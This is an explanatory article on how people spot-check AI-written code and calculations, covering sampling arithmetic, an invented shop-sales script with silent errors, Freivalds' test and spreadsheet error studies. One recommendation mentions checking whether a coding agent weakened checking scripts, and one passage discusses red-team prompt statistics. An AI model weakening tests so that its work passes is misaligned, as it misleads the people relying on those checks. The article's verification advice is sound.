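# Spot-checking AI-written code and calculations: how people do it and how much it catches

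## What spot-checking is and which errors it must find

Spot-checking means examining part of a piece of work and accepting the rest on that basis. For AI-written code or calculations, that part may be a few of the outputs or a few passages of the code. Researchers now commonly use AI to write code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two large German research organisations, in which 43.2% reported using AI this way. Someone who asks for a script and gets back a table of figures often looks at only a small part of the table before deciding whether to believe it.

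This kind of check provides evidence about a result but may well not settle whether the result is right. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use an AI system on their own tissue images. They use "verification" for checking activities that "do not necessarily establish that a result is correct".

### The common forms of check

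O'Brien and colleagues collected 527 written accounts from researchers who had used AI for programming and classified how these researchers judged the result. Most of the forms below come from that scheme.

- Running the code: starting it by hand and seeing that it finishes without an error message. Just over half of the accounts mention this, far more than mention anything else.
- Inspecting the output: looking at printed values, a table, a file or a plot.
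- Reading the code, in whole or in part.
- Manual recomputation: working out a value again by hand or with a separate tool, and comparing it with the AI's value.
- A known-answer test: running the code on an input whose correct output the user already knows.
- An agreement test: comparing the new code's outputs with those of an existing program on the same inputs.
- A test suite: a stored set of automated tests that programmers run after each change to a program.

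Independent recomputation goes further than any of these. A second person redoes the whole analysis from the source data, without using the first analyst's code or choices.

The word "test" is ambiguous here. Many researchers wrote "I tested it" when they apparently meant they had run the code once, and O'Brien and colleagues counted such answers as running the code. Furst (2026) uses "test" only for automated tests and calls everything else a "check" in *Verifying and Citing*, a teaching guide from the University of Delaware. He adds that formal tests are often not the most natural form of check for scientific code written for a single project.

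### Code that ran, and numbers that a model stated

The way an AI system produces a number determines what a user can check. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a number directly, as it would a word. Many products also let the model write a program, run it and use the result. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Code execution tool*, Claude answers simple arithmetic and simple unit conversions directly, and runs code for calculations with many steps, for data files, and when the user asks for it. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* states only that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks. One average in a conversation may therefore come from code and another directly from the model.

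When a model runs code, the run leaves a record. Anthropic's tool returns the commands, the printed output, any error text and a return code, which is zero if the command succeeded. In ChatGPT, a "View Analysis" link opens the Python code, according to *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a University of Colorado Colorado Springs help page. The user can read the program, run it again, or change an input and see whether the output changes as it should. If the model gives a number without running code, the user can recompute any working it wrote out but has no program to try on a different input.

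The COPILOT function that Microsoft tried out in Excel illustrates this contrast. An ordinary AVERAGE formula names the cells it averages, so anyone can redo the calculation, whereas the COPILOT function sent a prompt to a language model and displayed the reply. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* told users to avoid the function for numerical calculations and warned that its results might change over time even with the same inputs. The function never left preview, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) gives 14 September 2026 as its end date.

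### One script with four faults

In an invented example, the manager of a chain of four shops has a table of orders that lists the store, the quantity, the unit price in cents and the number of items later returned. A second table gives each store's region. The manager asks an AI system for a script that merges the two and reports average sales by region, by which the manager means the average value of an order in dollars, after returns. Such requests are fairly common. Data handling was the most frequent task in O'Brien and colleagues' accounts, and one respondent described the same kind of merge, "a somewhat complicated join on two dataframes".

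| Order | Store | Region (from the second table) | Quantity | Unit price (cents) | Items returned | Correct sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N1 | North | 2 | 3000 | 0 | $60 |
| 2 | N1 | North | 1 | 4000 | 0 | $40 |
| 3 | N2 | North | 4 | 2000 | 0 | $80 |
| 4 | N2 | North | 3 | 2000 | 0 | $60 |
| 5 | S1 | South | 5 | 1000 | 0 | $50 |
| 6 | S1 | South | 2 | 3500 | 0 | $70 |
| 7 | S2 | South | 5 | 4000 | 4 | $40 |
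| 8 | S2 | South | 4 | 4000 | 3 | $40 |

The correct averages are $60 for North and $50 for South. In each of the following cases, the script has one fault and the manager recomputes orders 1, 3 and 5 by hand.

| Fault in the script | Rows after the merge | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | $60 | $50 |
| Crash | none | none | none |
| Cents treated as dollars | 8 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Store S2 lost in the merge | 6 | $60 | $60 |
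| Returns not subtracted | 8 | $60 | $120 |

A crash is easy to catch. If the script looks for a column named "store_id" but the table's column is named "store", Python stops and prints an error, and the manager has no rows to recompute. Running the code is enough to catch this fault. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input, may well fix the crash before the manager sees anything. In that case the script has already passed the most common check, and running it again adds very little.

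The remaining faults are silent errors, where the code runs, the return code is zero and the output looks normal. Furst calls them "quiet hallucinations", to distinguish them from the loud ones that stop the program.

If the script never divides by 100, order 1 is $6,000 instead of $60, and every other order is wrong by the same factor. This is a systematic error, a single mistake that affects every output in the same way. A manager who remembers that the prices are in cents will see it on the first row, and checking the other two rows adds nothing. But a manager who reads 3000 off the table and multiplies by 2 will get 6,000 and record a match, so the recomputation works only if the checker knows the unit and applies it. The size of the average might also reveal this error, though a bar chart might not, because the bars keep their proportions. If the script had printed euros as dollars,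 even the average would have looked plausible.

The lost store is worse, because no sample from the merged table can reveal it. Suppose the second table spells S2 as "S-2". The script uses the merge function of pandas, the standard Python library for tables. By default, this function does an "inner" join, which keeps only the rows whose key (here the store code) appears in both tables. Orders 7 and 8 have no match, so the merge drops them without an error message, and South now looks level with North. The manager recomputes orders 1, 3 and 5 and finds them correct. Any other three rows in the merged table would also have been correct, because the fault is in the missing rows. This is an error of omission, meaning that data, cases or steps that should be in the result are missing.

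The manager could find the error by picking orders in the original table and looking for them in the merged one. Counting rows is quicker, since eight orders went in and six came out. The pandas function also has an "indicator" option that labels each row by the table or tables in which its key appears. To show the missing orders, it needs a "left" or "outer" join, because an inner join drops unmatched rows. A "validate" option can catch the opposite error, duplicated orders. If the second table listed S1 twice, the merge would return orders 5 and 6 twice each, and the South average would be $53.33. Data can also be lost without a merge. OpenAI warns that a file may upload successfully and still be too large or too complex for complete analysis.

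In the last version, the script multiplies quantity by price and ignores returns. Orders 1, 3 and 5 had no returns, so all three match. The manager concludes that an order in the South is worth twice as much as one in the North, when it is actually worth less. Checking order 7 would have revealed the error only if the manager subtracted the four returned items and got $40. A manager who just multiplied 5 by $40 would get $200, the same as the script.

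A specification error is a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. It can happen when a word like "sales" has several possible meanings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Definitions* for its retail survey subtracts refunds and allowances for returned merchandise from sales and excludes sales taxes collected from customers, but includes excise taxes that the manufacturer or wholesaler paid and passed along. "Average" is ambiguous too, since an average per store would differ from an average per order. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may choose a method that does not match their intent and suggests naming the method, grouping or column they need, but users can do this only if they notice that there is a choice.

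### Why people check only a sample

Eight orders can be checked in full in a few minutes. With 80,000, recomputing every row by hand is the labour the script was supposed to save, and an independent recomputation can take as much work as the original analysis. Even partial checking takes considerable time. Hugie and colleagues cite a study of 21 programmers who spent an average of 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, a code-completion assistant. One of the biologists in their own study needed 24 minutes and changes to a script after a first failed run just to get a working view of the data.

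Other trades use sampling for the same reason. According to the statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, factories inspect a sample of a batch when testing destroys the item, or when inspecting every item would cost too much or take too long. The purpose is to decide whether to accept the batch, not to estimate its quality. For audits of company accounts, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, accepts some uncertainty in the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB justifies this by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that could follow from a wrong decision based on a sample.

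People who use AI probably don't weigh both sides. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI system when checking its output took more effort, which fits the first half of the auditors' rule but leaves out the second. The effort involved is a good reason not to recompute 80,000 rows, but it doesn't justify failing to count them before and after a merge. That count takes a line or two of code however many rows there are, and it would have exposed the missing store.

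### What teaching material recommends

Furst's guide matches the check to the kind of code:

- For a one-line change in code that the user understands, read the change.
- For a new function with a clear purpose, run it on inputs whose answer the user can compute or look up.
- For code that calls an unfamiliar library, look up the functions in the library's documentation, since models sometimes invent names that sound real.
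- For mathematics, units or numerical methods, go through the working on paper or use a known input.
- For changes that a coding agent made across several files, read the changes, run the usual checks, and see whether the agent weakened any of the checking scripts.

He puts numerical methods, statistics and anything with units in his "low trust" group, more because of the harm a mistake would do than because of how often models fail there. His reasoning is similar to the auditors'.

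*Vibe Coding Guidelines*, from EEPS at Washington University in St. Louis, says that students who have an AI write their code must at least try a simple case with a known answer, try an edge case such as empty input or missing data, and look over the ranges, types and sizes of the output. It also states, "Running successfully is not evidence of correctness." Its list of common failures includes inconsistent units and values dropped without notice, which are two of the shop manager's four faults. For the returns, the more useful rule is to write down the expected output and the assumptions before any code exists. Neither guide offers figures on how many errors students catch by following it, so this is advice from experience.

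Both guides leave the user to choose the known answer. Furst wants at least one check to come from the user, because a check that the AI wrote tests the AI's interpretation of the goal. In the shop example, such a check would probably multiply quantity by price, just as the script does, and pass. A lesson from Bootstrap, a school computing curriculum, adds that the input must be able to expose the fault. Its example is code that should pick out the cats from a table of shelter animals. A table that contains only cats is useless as a test, because code that does nothing would return the right answer. Similarly, the script that loses S2 and the script that ignores returns would both pass a test on a table in which every store code matches and no customer returns anything. Adding one row with a misspelled store and one with a returned item would expose both faults, provided that the manager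 has worked out the correct averages beforehand.

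## How much a sample of checks can show

The shop manager checked only three of the eight orders. Checking more orders helps a lot with some errors but makes no difference with others. A short formula gives the chance of finding an error with a larger sample.

### The chance of finding an error

The formula uses the number of checks, n; the share of items that are wrong, p; and the recognition rate, r, which is the probability that a checker who looks at a wrong item notices the error. In experiments, people inspecting spreadsheets have recognition rates well below 1.

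A checker who picks an item at random gets a wrong one with probability p, and then notices the error with probability r. One check therefore finds an error with probability pr and finds nothing with probability 1 − pr. If the checks are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − pr)^n. The chance that at least one check finds an error is the remainder:

1 − (1 − pr)^n

Suppose that an AI-written script produces a table of 2,000 rows and that 40 of them are wrong, so p is 0.02.

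| Random checks | Chance of finding an error if r = 1 | Chance if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 33% | 21% |
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |
| 149 | 95% | 83% |
| 249 | 99% | 95% |

If 2% of items contain an error, a checker who never overlooks one will still find none in 20 random checks about two times out of three. A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes 149 checks, because 0.98^n first drops below 0.05 at n = 149. A checker who recognises only 60% of errors needs 249.

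The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of wrong rows than on the length of the table. A table of 200,000 rows with 4,000 wrong ones would also take 149 checks, and the PCAOB tells auditors that the number of items has virtually no effect on sample size unless that number is very small. The formula allows the same row to be picked twice, so a checker who avoids repeats needs only 143 of the 2,000 rows. If only 4 of the 2,000 rows were wrong, a 95% chance of finding at least one would require checking about 1,050 different rows, over half the table.

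A sample that finds one error can also miss most of the others. On average, 149 checks find about three of the 40 wrong rows, so correcting only those leaves about 37. It makes more sense to look for the cause, as the PCAOB expects auditors to do when they find errors in a sample.

### When every check comes back clean

In practice nobody knows p beforehand. But a user who checks 20 rows and finds them all correct can use the formula to work out how large p could be while still leaving at least a 5% chance of that result. Chances below 5% are conventionally considered very unlikely.

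With r = 1, if n random checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death or complication.

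For 20 checks, the rule gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 13.9%, or 278 of the 2,000 rows. If 278 rows were wrong, 20 random checks would still all come back clean about one time in twenty. Twenty clean checks therefore don't rule out 278 wrong rows, though they don't make that number likely.

The bound applies to pr, the rate of errors that the checker would notice. At r = 0.6, the limit on p rises to about 23%, or 460 rows. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, makes a similar point about trials that report no side effects. It advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the trial followed and for how long.

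Auditors use the same arithmetic. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 60 items with no deviations may be enough to conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the audit office of the U.S. Congress publishes for audits of federal agencies, accepts 45 clean items for a 5% limit at 90% confidence and 58 at 95%, where the formula gives 59. These sample sizes are large enough only if auditors recognize nearly every error in the items they examine. The PCAOB's risk model explicitly assumes that the risk of overlooking one is negligible, because audit firms have quality controls. A lone user who recognizes 60% of errors (r = 0.6) would need 99 clean checks, not 59, to support a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

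GAO also warns auditors who find too many errors in a sample not to add more items and judge the larger sample by the same table. The table allows no errors in 45 items and one error in 78. If the true error rate is 5%, an auditor who checks 45 items and accepts only if all are correct will wrongly accept about 10% of the time. If the auditor may also respond to a single error by checking 33 more items and accepting if those are all correct, the figure rises to about 14%. People make much the same mistake when they find one bad row in an AI-written table, decide it was a fluke and check a few more.

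The rule of three doesn't account for what the user knew before checking. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge, and warns that using a cautious upper bound in a later decision can backfire. A user who treated the 13.9% upper bound as the expected error rate might discard a good table. Past experience can give a more useful answer. Suppose 30% of similar scripts have had a fault that spoils 2% of rows, and the others have been correct. After 20 clean checks with r = 1, the probability that this script has the fault falls only from 30% to 22%.

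A sample may also miss some kinds of error entirely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates upper bounds on the chance of meeting a type of failure not yet seen in testing. Its experiment draws 3,000 sessions in each of 1,000 simulated trials from a set of 4,961 coding sessions with known failure types, so the bounds can be compared with the true chance. The Good–Turing method gives a simple estimate of this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of checks. If 20 checks find three errors, each of a different kind, the next check has roughly a 15% chance of finding a fourth kind.

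### Which rows to check

All of these figures assume random selection. Someone who checks the first screen of rows in a file is using a convenience sample, meaning the items that were easiest to reach.

Suppose the 2,000 rows are sorted by region, with 40 rows for each of 50 regions. All 40 errors are in region 37, perhaps because its source file used a different date format. The first 20 rows all belong to region 1 and are correct. The user could check the first 1,440 rows without seeing an error.

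Twenty random rows still have a 33% chance of including an error, because each draw has a 2% chance of landing on a wrong row wherever the wrong rows are. A stratified sample, in which the user divides the table into groups and draws at random within each one, does better here. If the user draws one row from each of the 50 regions, the sample is certain to include an error, because every row in region 37 is wrong.

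| 50 checks | Chance of finding an error if r = 1 | Chance if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 rows | 0% | 0% |
| 50 random rows | 64% | 45% |
| One random row from each region | 100% | 60% |

The advantage of stratifying depends on choosing groups that match the fault. If 40 of the regions had one wrong row each, the stratified sample would find an error 64% of the time, the same as the random one. The PCAOB allows smaller samples when auditors group similar items by a characteristic related to the purpose of the test, such as their value. For an AI-written script, sensible groups might be source files, years or date formats, since code often fails on one of these and works on the rest.

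People often take every fiftieth row instead of choosing rows at random, and the PCAOB accepts such a systematic sample if it starts at a random row. But this method can fail badly when the table has a repeating pattern. If the table lists the same 50 regions in the same order each month, every row in the sample comes from the same region.

A sample of rows picked here and there without a system is harder to judge. GAO calls such a sample "haphazard" and states that an auditor cannot calculate its precision at a given confidence level. When an auditor picks items because they look suspicious, GAO says the results apply only to those items and that projecting them onto the others is incorrect. The same limit applies to a user who checks only the ten largest sales. GAO's remedy is to check all the very large items and draw a sample from the rest.

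Auditors can also give each dollar, instead of each row, the same chance of selection. A $10,000 row is then 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 row, which suits someone who cares about the total. But this method is poor at catching amounts that are too low. A row that the script wrongly set to zero can never be selected, because it has no dollars.

### Typing errors and program faults

The formula treats the checks as independent. This is reasonable when a person types 2,000 rows and occasionally hits the wrong key, because one slip doesn't cause the next. But a program applies the same instructions to every row, so a mistake in it tends to affect all rows of the same kind.

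For a systematic error such as the shop script's mix-up of cents and dollars, p is 1 and a single check can expose it. But a checker can also repeat the same mistake. A manager who forgets on the first row that prices are in cents will probably forget on the twentieth. If 60% of managers remember the unit and 40% never think of it, the chance of finding the fault is 60% whether they check one row or twenty. For twenty checks, the formula gives almost 100% (p = 1, r = 0.6, n = 20), which is far too high in this case.

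A small random sample will probably miss a fault in a rare branch, a part of the program that runs only under an uncommon condition. Suppose the script mishandles orders from 29 February, a date that comes up once in 1,461 days. If orders arrive evenly, a random sample would need about 4,400 orders to have a 95% chance of including one from that date, and the checker would still have to recognise the error. A user who thinks of leap years can test the branch with a single order dated 29 February.

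*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to test prompts that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a set of 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough.

Checking random rows gives evidence about the table as a whole, but they would almost never reach some branches of the code. To test such a branch, someone has to suspect it exists and choose an input that reaches it. Reading the code is one way to find these branches.

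### Errors that no sample of outputs reveals

A user can check every row of the output and still miss some errors. The script that lost store S2 produced six correct rows, so p was zero in the merged table and the check would have missed the error for any value of n.

In auditing, the PCAOB points out that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to draw the sample from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from shipping documents and trace each shipment to the accounts. GAO distinguishes this kind of test, which goes from an independent list to the accounts to find what is missing, from one that goes from the accounts to the documents to check that recorded transactions really happened.

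The formula works again if the user samples from the original table instead of the merged one. If the merge dropped 40 of 2,000 orders, a random sample of 20 original orders would include at least one missing order 33% of the time. Neither this sample nor a row count would reveal orders that were already missing when the manager exported the original table. Finding those would take an outside record, such as till receipts or bank deposits.

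A specification error can go unrecognized even in the items the manager checks. If the manager ignores returns just as the script does, r is zero, and so is the chance of finding the error, however large n is. The PCAOB classes this under "nonsampling risk", which covers unsuitable procedures and overlooked errors, and notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. To find the error, the manager has to compare the calculation with something outside the output, such as a written definition of sales or a published total that already subtracts returns.

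### Freivalds' test for matrix products

For a few kinds of calculation, mathematicians have proved how often a quick check can miss an error. One of the simplest such checks, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s, tests the product of two matrices.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, the computer takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For two grids of 1,000 by 1,000, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose that a program returns a grid C and claims that it equals AB. One round of Freivalds' test goes as follows:

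1. Toss a coin for each column of C, and write the results as a column v of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by v, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Bv).
3. Multiply C by v.
4. Compare the two columns of numbers. If they differ, C is wrong. If they agree, C passes the round.

Step 2 saves time because it never multiplies A by B. Multiplying a grid by a column takes a million steps, compared with a billion for multiplying two grids, so a round takes about three million.

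For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose that the program returns (4, 6) and (10, 13), with an error in the last entry. Two coin tosses have four equally likely results:

| v | A(Bv) | Cv | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
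| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error found |

The round finds the error whenever the second toss is a one, which happens half the time. A wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrix or the pattern of errors. This is because, if all the coin tosses are fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that toss from zero to one changes the difference between Cv and A(Bv) in that entry's row by the amount of the error. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two equally likely tosses exposes the error.

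A correct C always passes, so a single failure proves there is an error. Each round uses new coin tosses, so the rounds are independent, and a wrong C passes 10 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,024 and 20 rounds with probability below one in a million. By comparison, if one of the million entries is wrong, recomputing 20 random entries has only a 0.002% chance of finding it. Freivalds' test does much better because each round combines entries from all over the grid, while recomputing an entry checks only that entry.

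The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Most scientific software rounds its decimals, so the two columns may differ slightly even when C is right. The user then has to allow a small difference, and a real error smaller than that allowance can pass.

### Spot-checkers and sorted lists

*Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) gives the term "spot-checker" a precise meaning in computer science. A spot-checker must run in much less time than it would take to read the whole input and output. With probability at least 3/4, it must pass a correct output, and with at least the same probability, it must fail one that is far from correct. Repeating the check can bring both probabilities as close to 1 as the user likes.

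What counts as "far" from correct depends on the problem. For sorting, Ergün and colleagues count the insertions and deletions needed to turn the output into the correctly sorted list, as a share of the list's length. The user chooses a limit, ε, such as 5%. The guarantee covers only outputs beyond that limit, so an output with only a few errors may pass.

They considered a weaker definition in which the checker catches a wrong output with some probability, however small. They rejected it because a very wrong output could then pass most of the time. Many everyday spot checks meet only the weaker definition.

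How much a sample of checks catches depends on where the checker looks. One way to test whether a list is sorted is to pick random pairs of neighbours and see whether they are in order. In the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 1, 2, 3, only one of the six neighbouring pairs, 7 and 1, is out of order, although three of the seven numbers are in the wrong part of the list. In a sorted list of 2,000 numbers with its halves swapped, only one pair in 1,999 would be out of order. Comparing random pairs from anywhere in the list would easily catch the swapped halves, but it would almost always miss the errors in a long list that starts 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and continues the same way, with each number swapped with its neighbour.

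One test that Ergün and colleagues propose uses binary search to check whether a list of numbers is sorted. The checker picks a random position, notes the number there, and searches for it as if the list were sorted. The search starts at the middle entry, goes left if the number is smaller and right if it is larger, and repeats this in the remaining half. If the search doesn't find the number, the list fails the test.

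If the checker picks 2 from the seven-number list, the search starts at the middle entry, 7, so it goes left to 4, 5, 6. The middle of those is 5, so it goes left again to 4 and ends without finding 2. Searches for 1 and 3 fail in the same way, and the other four numbers pass, so a round catches this list with probability 3/7.

To prove this, take any two numbers that the search can find. At some point the search for the smaller number goes left and the search for the larger goes right, so the two must be in the right order. All the numbers that the search can find therefore form a sorted list once the others are removed. If more than a share ε of a list's numbers would have to be removed to leave the rest sorted, more than a share ε must fail the search. The University of Washington's *CSE 522* lecture notes show that such a list passes 2/ε rounds with probability below 1/7.

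With a million numbers and ε = 5%, this means 40 rounds of about 20 look-ups each, or about 800 look-ups. Deciding whether a list is exactly sorted requires reading all of it, as Raskhodnikova explains in lecture slides for a Boston University course. The spot-checker needs so few look-ups only because it tolerates small faults.

A sorted list may still be wrong, because the program might have replaced some of the input numbers with others. Ergün and colleagues therefore add a second test, which picks random numbers from the input and searches for them in the output. Auditors test in the same direction when they look for missing sales.

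### What everyday checks lack

Both methods start from an exact statement of the right answer. In one, C must equal AB, and in the other, the output must contain the input's numbers in increasing order. The shop manager's request for "average sales by region" was much vaguer. Both methods also need the original input, and they choose random items in a way that suits the problem. A computer does the comparing and doesn't overlook mismatches, so r is effectively 1.

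Few AI-written scripts consist of a single operation for which someone has proved such a result, although statisticians have a test with some of the same qualities, simulation-based calibration, for certain kinds of model. The shop manager can still use part of the idea by checking a relation between input and output that must hold for any set of orders. For example, the merge should not change the total quantity. The original table contains 26 items and the merged table without S2 contains 17, so comparing the totals catches the lost store. This check reads every row, so it is slower than a true spot-checker, but a computer can add up 80,000 quantities almost instantly. It would not catch the missing returns, because ignoring them doesn't change the quantity column.

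## Spreadsheets and data entry: how well people find errors by inspection

Long before AI assistants existed, researchers planted errors in spreadsheets and asked people to find them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people found 60% of the errors on average in nine such experiments, which had over 1,000 participants in total. The recognition rate of 0.6 in the previous section's examples is therefore realistic for spreadsheets. Proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors, while programmers working alone find only 20% to 40% of the errors in code they inspect.

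### Eight planted errors

In one of the best-known of these experiments, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii gave 60 undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight planted errors (*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 1999). The students first inspected it alone, and Panko tried to keep them from rushing. They found 63% of the errors on average, or about five of the eight, and overestimated how well they had done. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three, which found 83%.

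The groups did better only because they pooled the errors their members had already found alone. No group found an error that all of its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found. The spreadsheet was also small. It had about 20 different formulas and took the students about 45 minutes to inspect, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and the American accounting law of that name. The students did worse on cells with longer formulas.

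The group result also shows that some errors are much harder to see than others. If all eight had been equally hard and the students had worked independently, groups of three would have missed only about 5% of the errors (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37) and found 95%, instead of the 83% they did find. Some errors must have escaped most of the students, so a second or third reader adds less than the average detection rate suggests.

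Detection rates can vary widely from one error to another. In a 2004 study by Anderson, described in Panko's 2016 review, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors, and none of them found all 14. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors. The detection rate was below 40% for half of the errors and below 10% for three of them.

Panko reports that people are particularly bad at noticing omissions, especially when the author left something out because they misunderstood the situation. Software that scans spreadsheets for errors also has trouble finding them. Panko (2007) points out in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that a developer who forgets one of a company's ten main costs is unlikely to leave a blank row where it should have been.

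### Looking at a wrong cell and missing the error

The share of errors found can understate the recognition rate, because a participant may never have looked at some of the wrong cells. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, dealt with this by recording which cells people selected and for how long. They gave 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors and asked them to correct any they found.

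| Type of error | Planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Spelling and other clerical | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals probably found few clerical errors because most of them thought such errors irrelevant. People find far more errors of a kind they are looking for. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same spreadsheet, the researchers told students that it might contain spelling errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors.

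Participants who looked at more cells corrected more errors. The number of cells that a participant selected for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Some of the 28% of errors that the professionals missed were therefore probably in cells they skipped, so they probably recognized somewhat more than 72% of the errors in the cells they did look at.

But people sometimes looked at a cell and still missed the error in it. One formula was supposed to give a warning when expenses exceeded 70,000, but the planted error had changed the limit to 7,000. A note on the spreadsheet gave the correct figure. Nearly all the professionals went to this cell exactly twice, and those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds there the first time and 12 the second. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid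 suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine the number in it.

Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Five of the 13 professionals (38%) corrected the error, and another six (46%) noticed that something was wrong but put in a wrong replacement. The sample is small, but a user who notices a bad figure in an AI's output and fixes it by hand could easily make the same kind of mistake.

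### Typing the data twice

Much of a checker's work is comparing one list of values with another, which is simpler than reading formulas. Psychologists who type paper questionnaires into a computer face this task constantly. In visual checking, they compare each typed value with the paper by eye. In double entry, they type everything a second time, have the computer compare the two versions, and go back to the paper wherever the versions differ.

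A single wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero, so it matters how data are entered and checked. Kimberly Barchard, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, compared methods of doing this in several experiments. In *Preventing human error* (2011), Barchard and Pace randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking, or typing the data once without a check. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets.

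Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets that they had already typed. They asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors by one of four methods, including double entry, reading the data aloud alone, and reading it aloud with a partner. Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other three, as it had been in earlier comparisons with visual checking and with reading to a partner. It was also slower than reading aloud alone, and many researchers avoid it because it takes so long.

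Double entry works because the checker produces a second value without relying on the first. If each typist gets 1% of values wrong at random, both will be wrong at the same place only about once in 10,000 values, and even then the two errors may differ. The computer finds every mismatch, whereas in visual checking a person has to notice each one. Double entry can still fail when both typists misread unclear handwriting in the same way.

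The students who used double entry left some errors. Each time, they had made the two versions match each other instead of the paper original, and sometimes they introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

Someone who recomputes an AI's figure by hand can apply both findings. It is better to work out the value before looking at the AI's answer, because the check is then more like double entry than visual checking. If the two values differ, the user should go back to the source data, because it is tempting to redo the hand calculation until it matches the AI's answer.

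### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

A famous spreadsheet error in economics went uncorrected for about three years. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth in 20 advanced countries at different levels of public debt. For 1946 to 2009, they reported average growth of about 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the paper widely.

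Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated the last figure as 2.2% in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* They found that the spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The averages for the longer period 1790 to 2009 left out the same five countries because the range stopped at row 19 instead of row 24.

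Only Belgium's omission affected the −0.1% figure. Belgium had 25 years of high debt, during which its growth averaged 2.6%. Austria and Denmark had no years with debt above 90% of GDP. Australia and Canada did, but Reinhart and Rogoff had already left those years out on purpose.

They had also left out New Zealand's figures for 1946 to 1949. This choice had a large effect because they averaged each country's high-debt years first and then gave every country the same weight. New Zealand's only remaining high-debt year was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and this one year counted as much as 19 years of British data. New Zealand's average was 2.6% with the missing years included. A copying error also turned the −7.6% into −7.9%, which double entry would probably have caught.

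Herndon and colleagues calculated the effect of each choice separately and in combination:

| What the calculation includes | Average growth when debt exceeds 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Wrong row range only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Wrong row range and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Wrong row range and equal country weights | 1.4% |
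| Omitted years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

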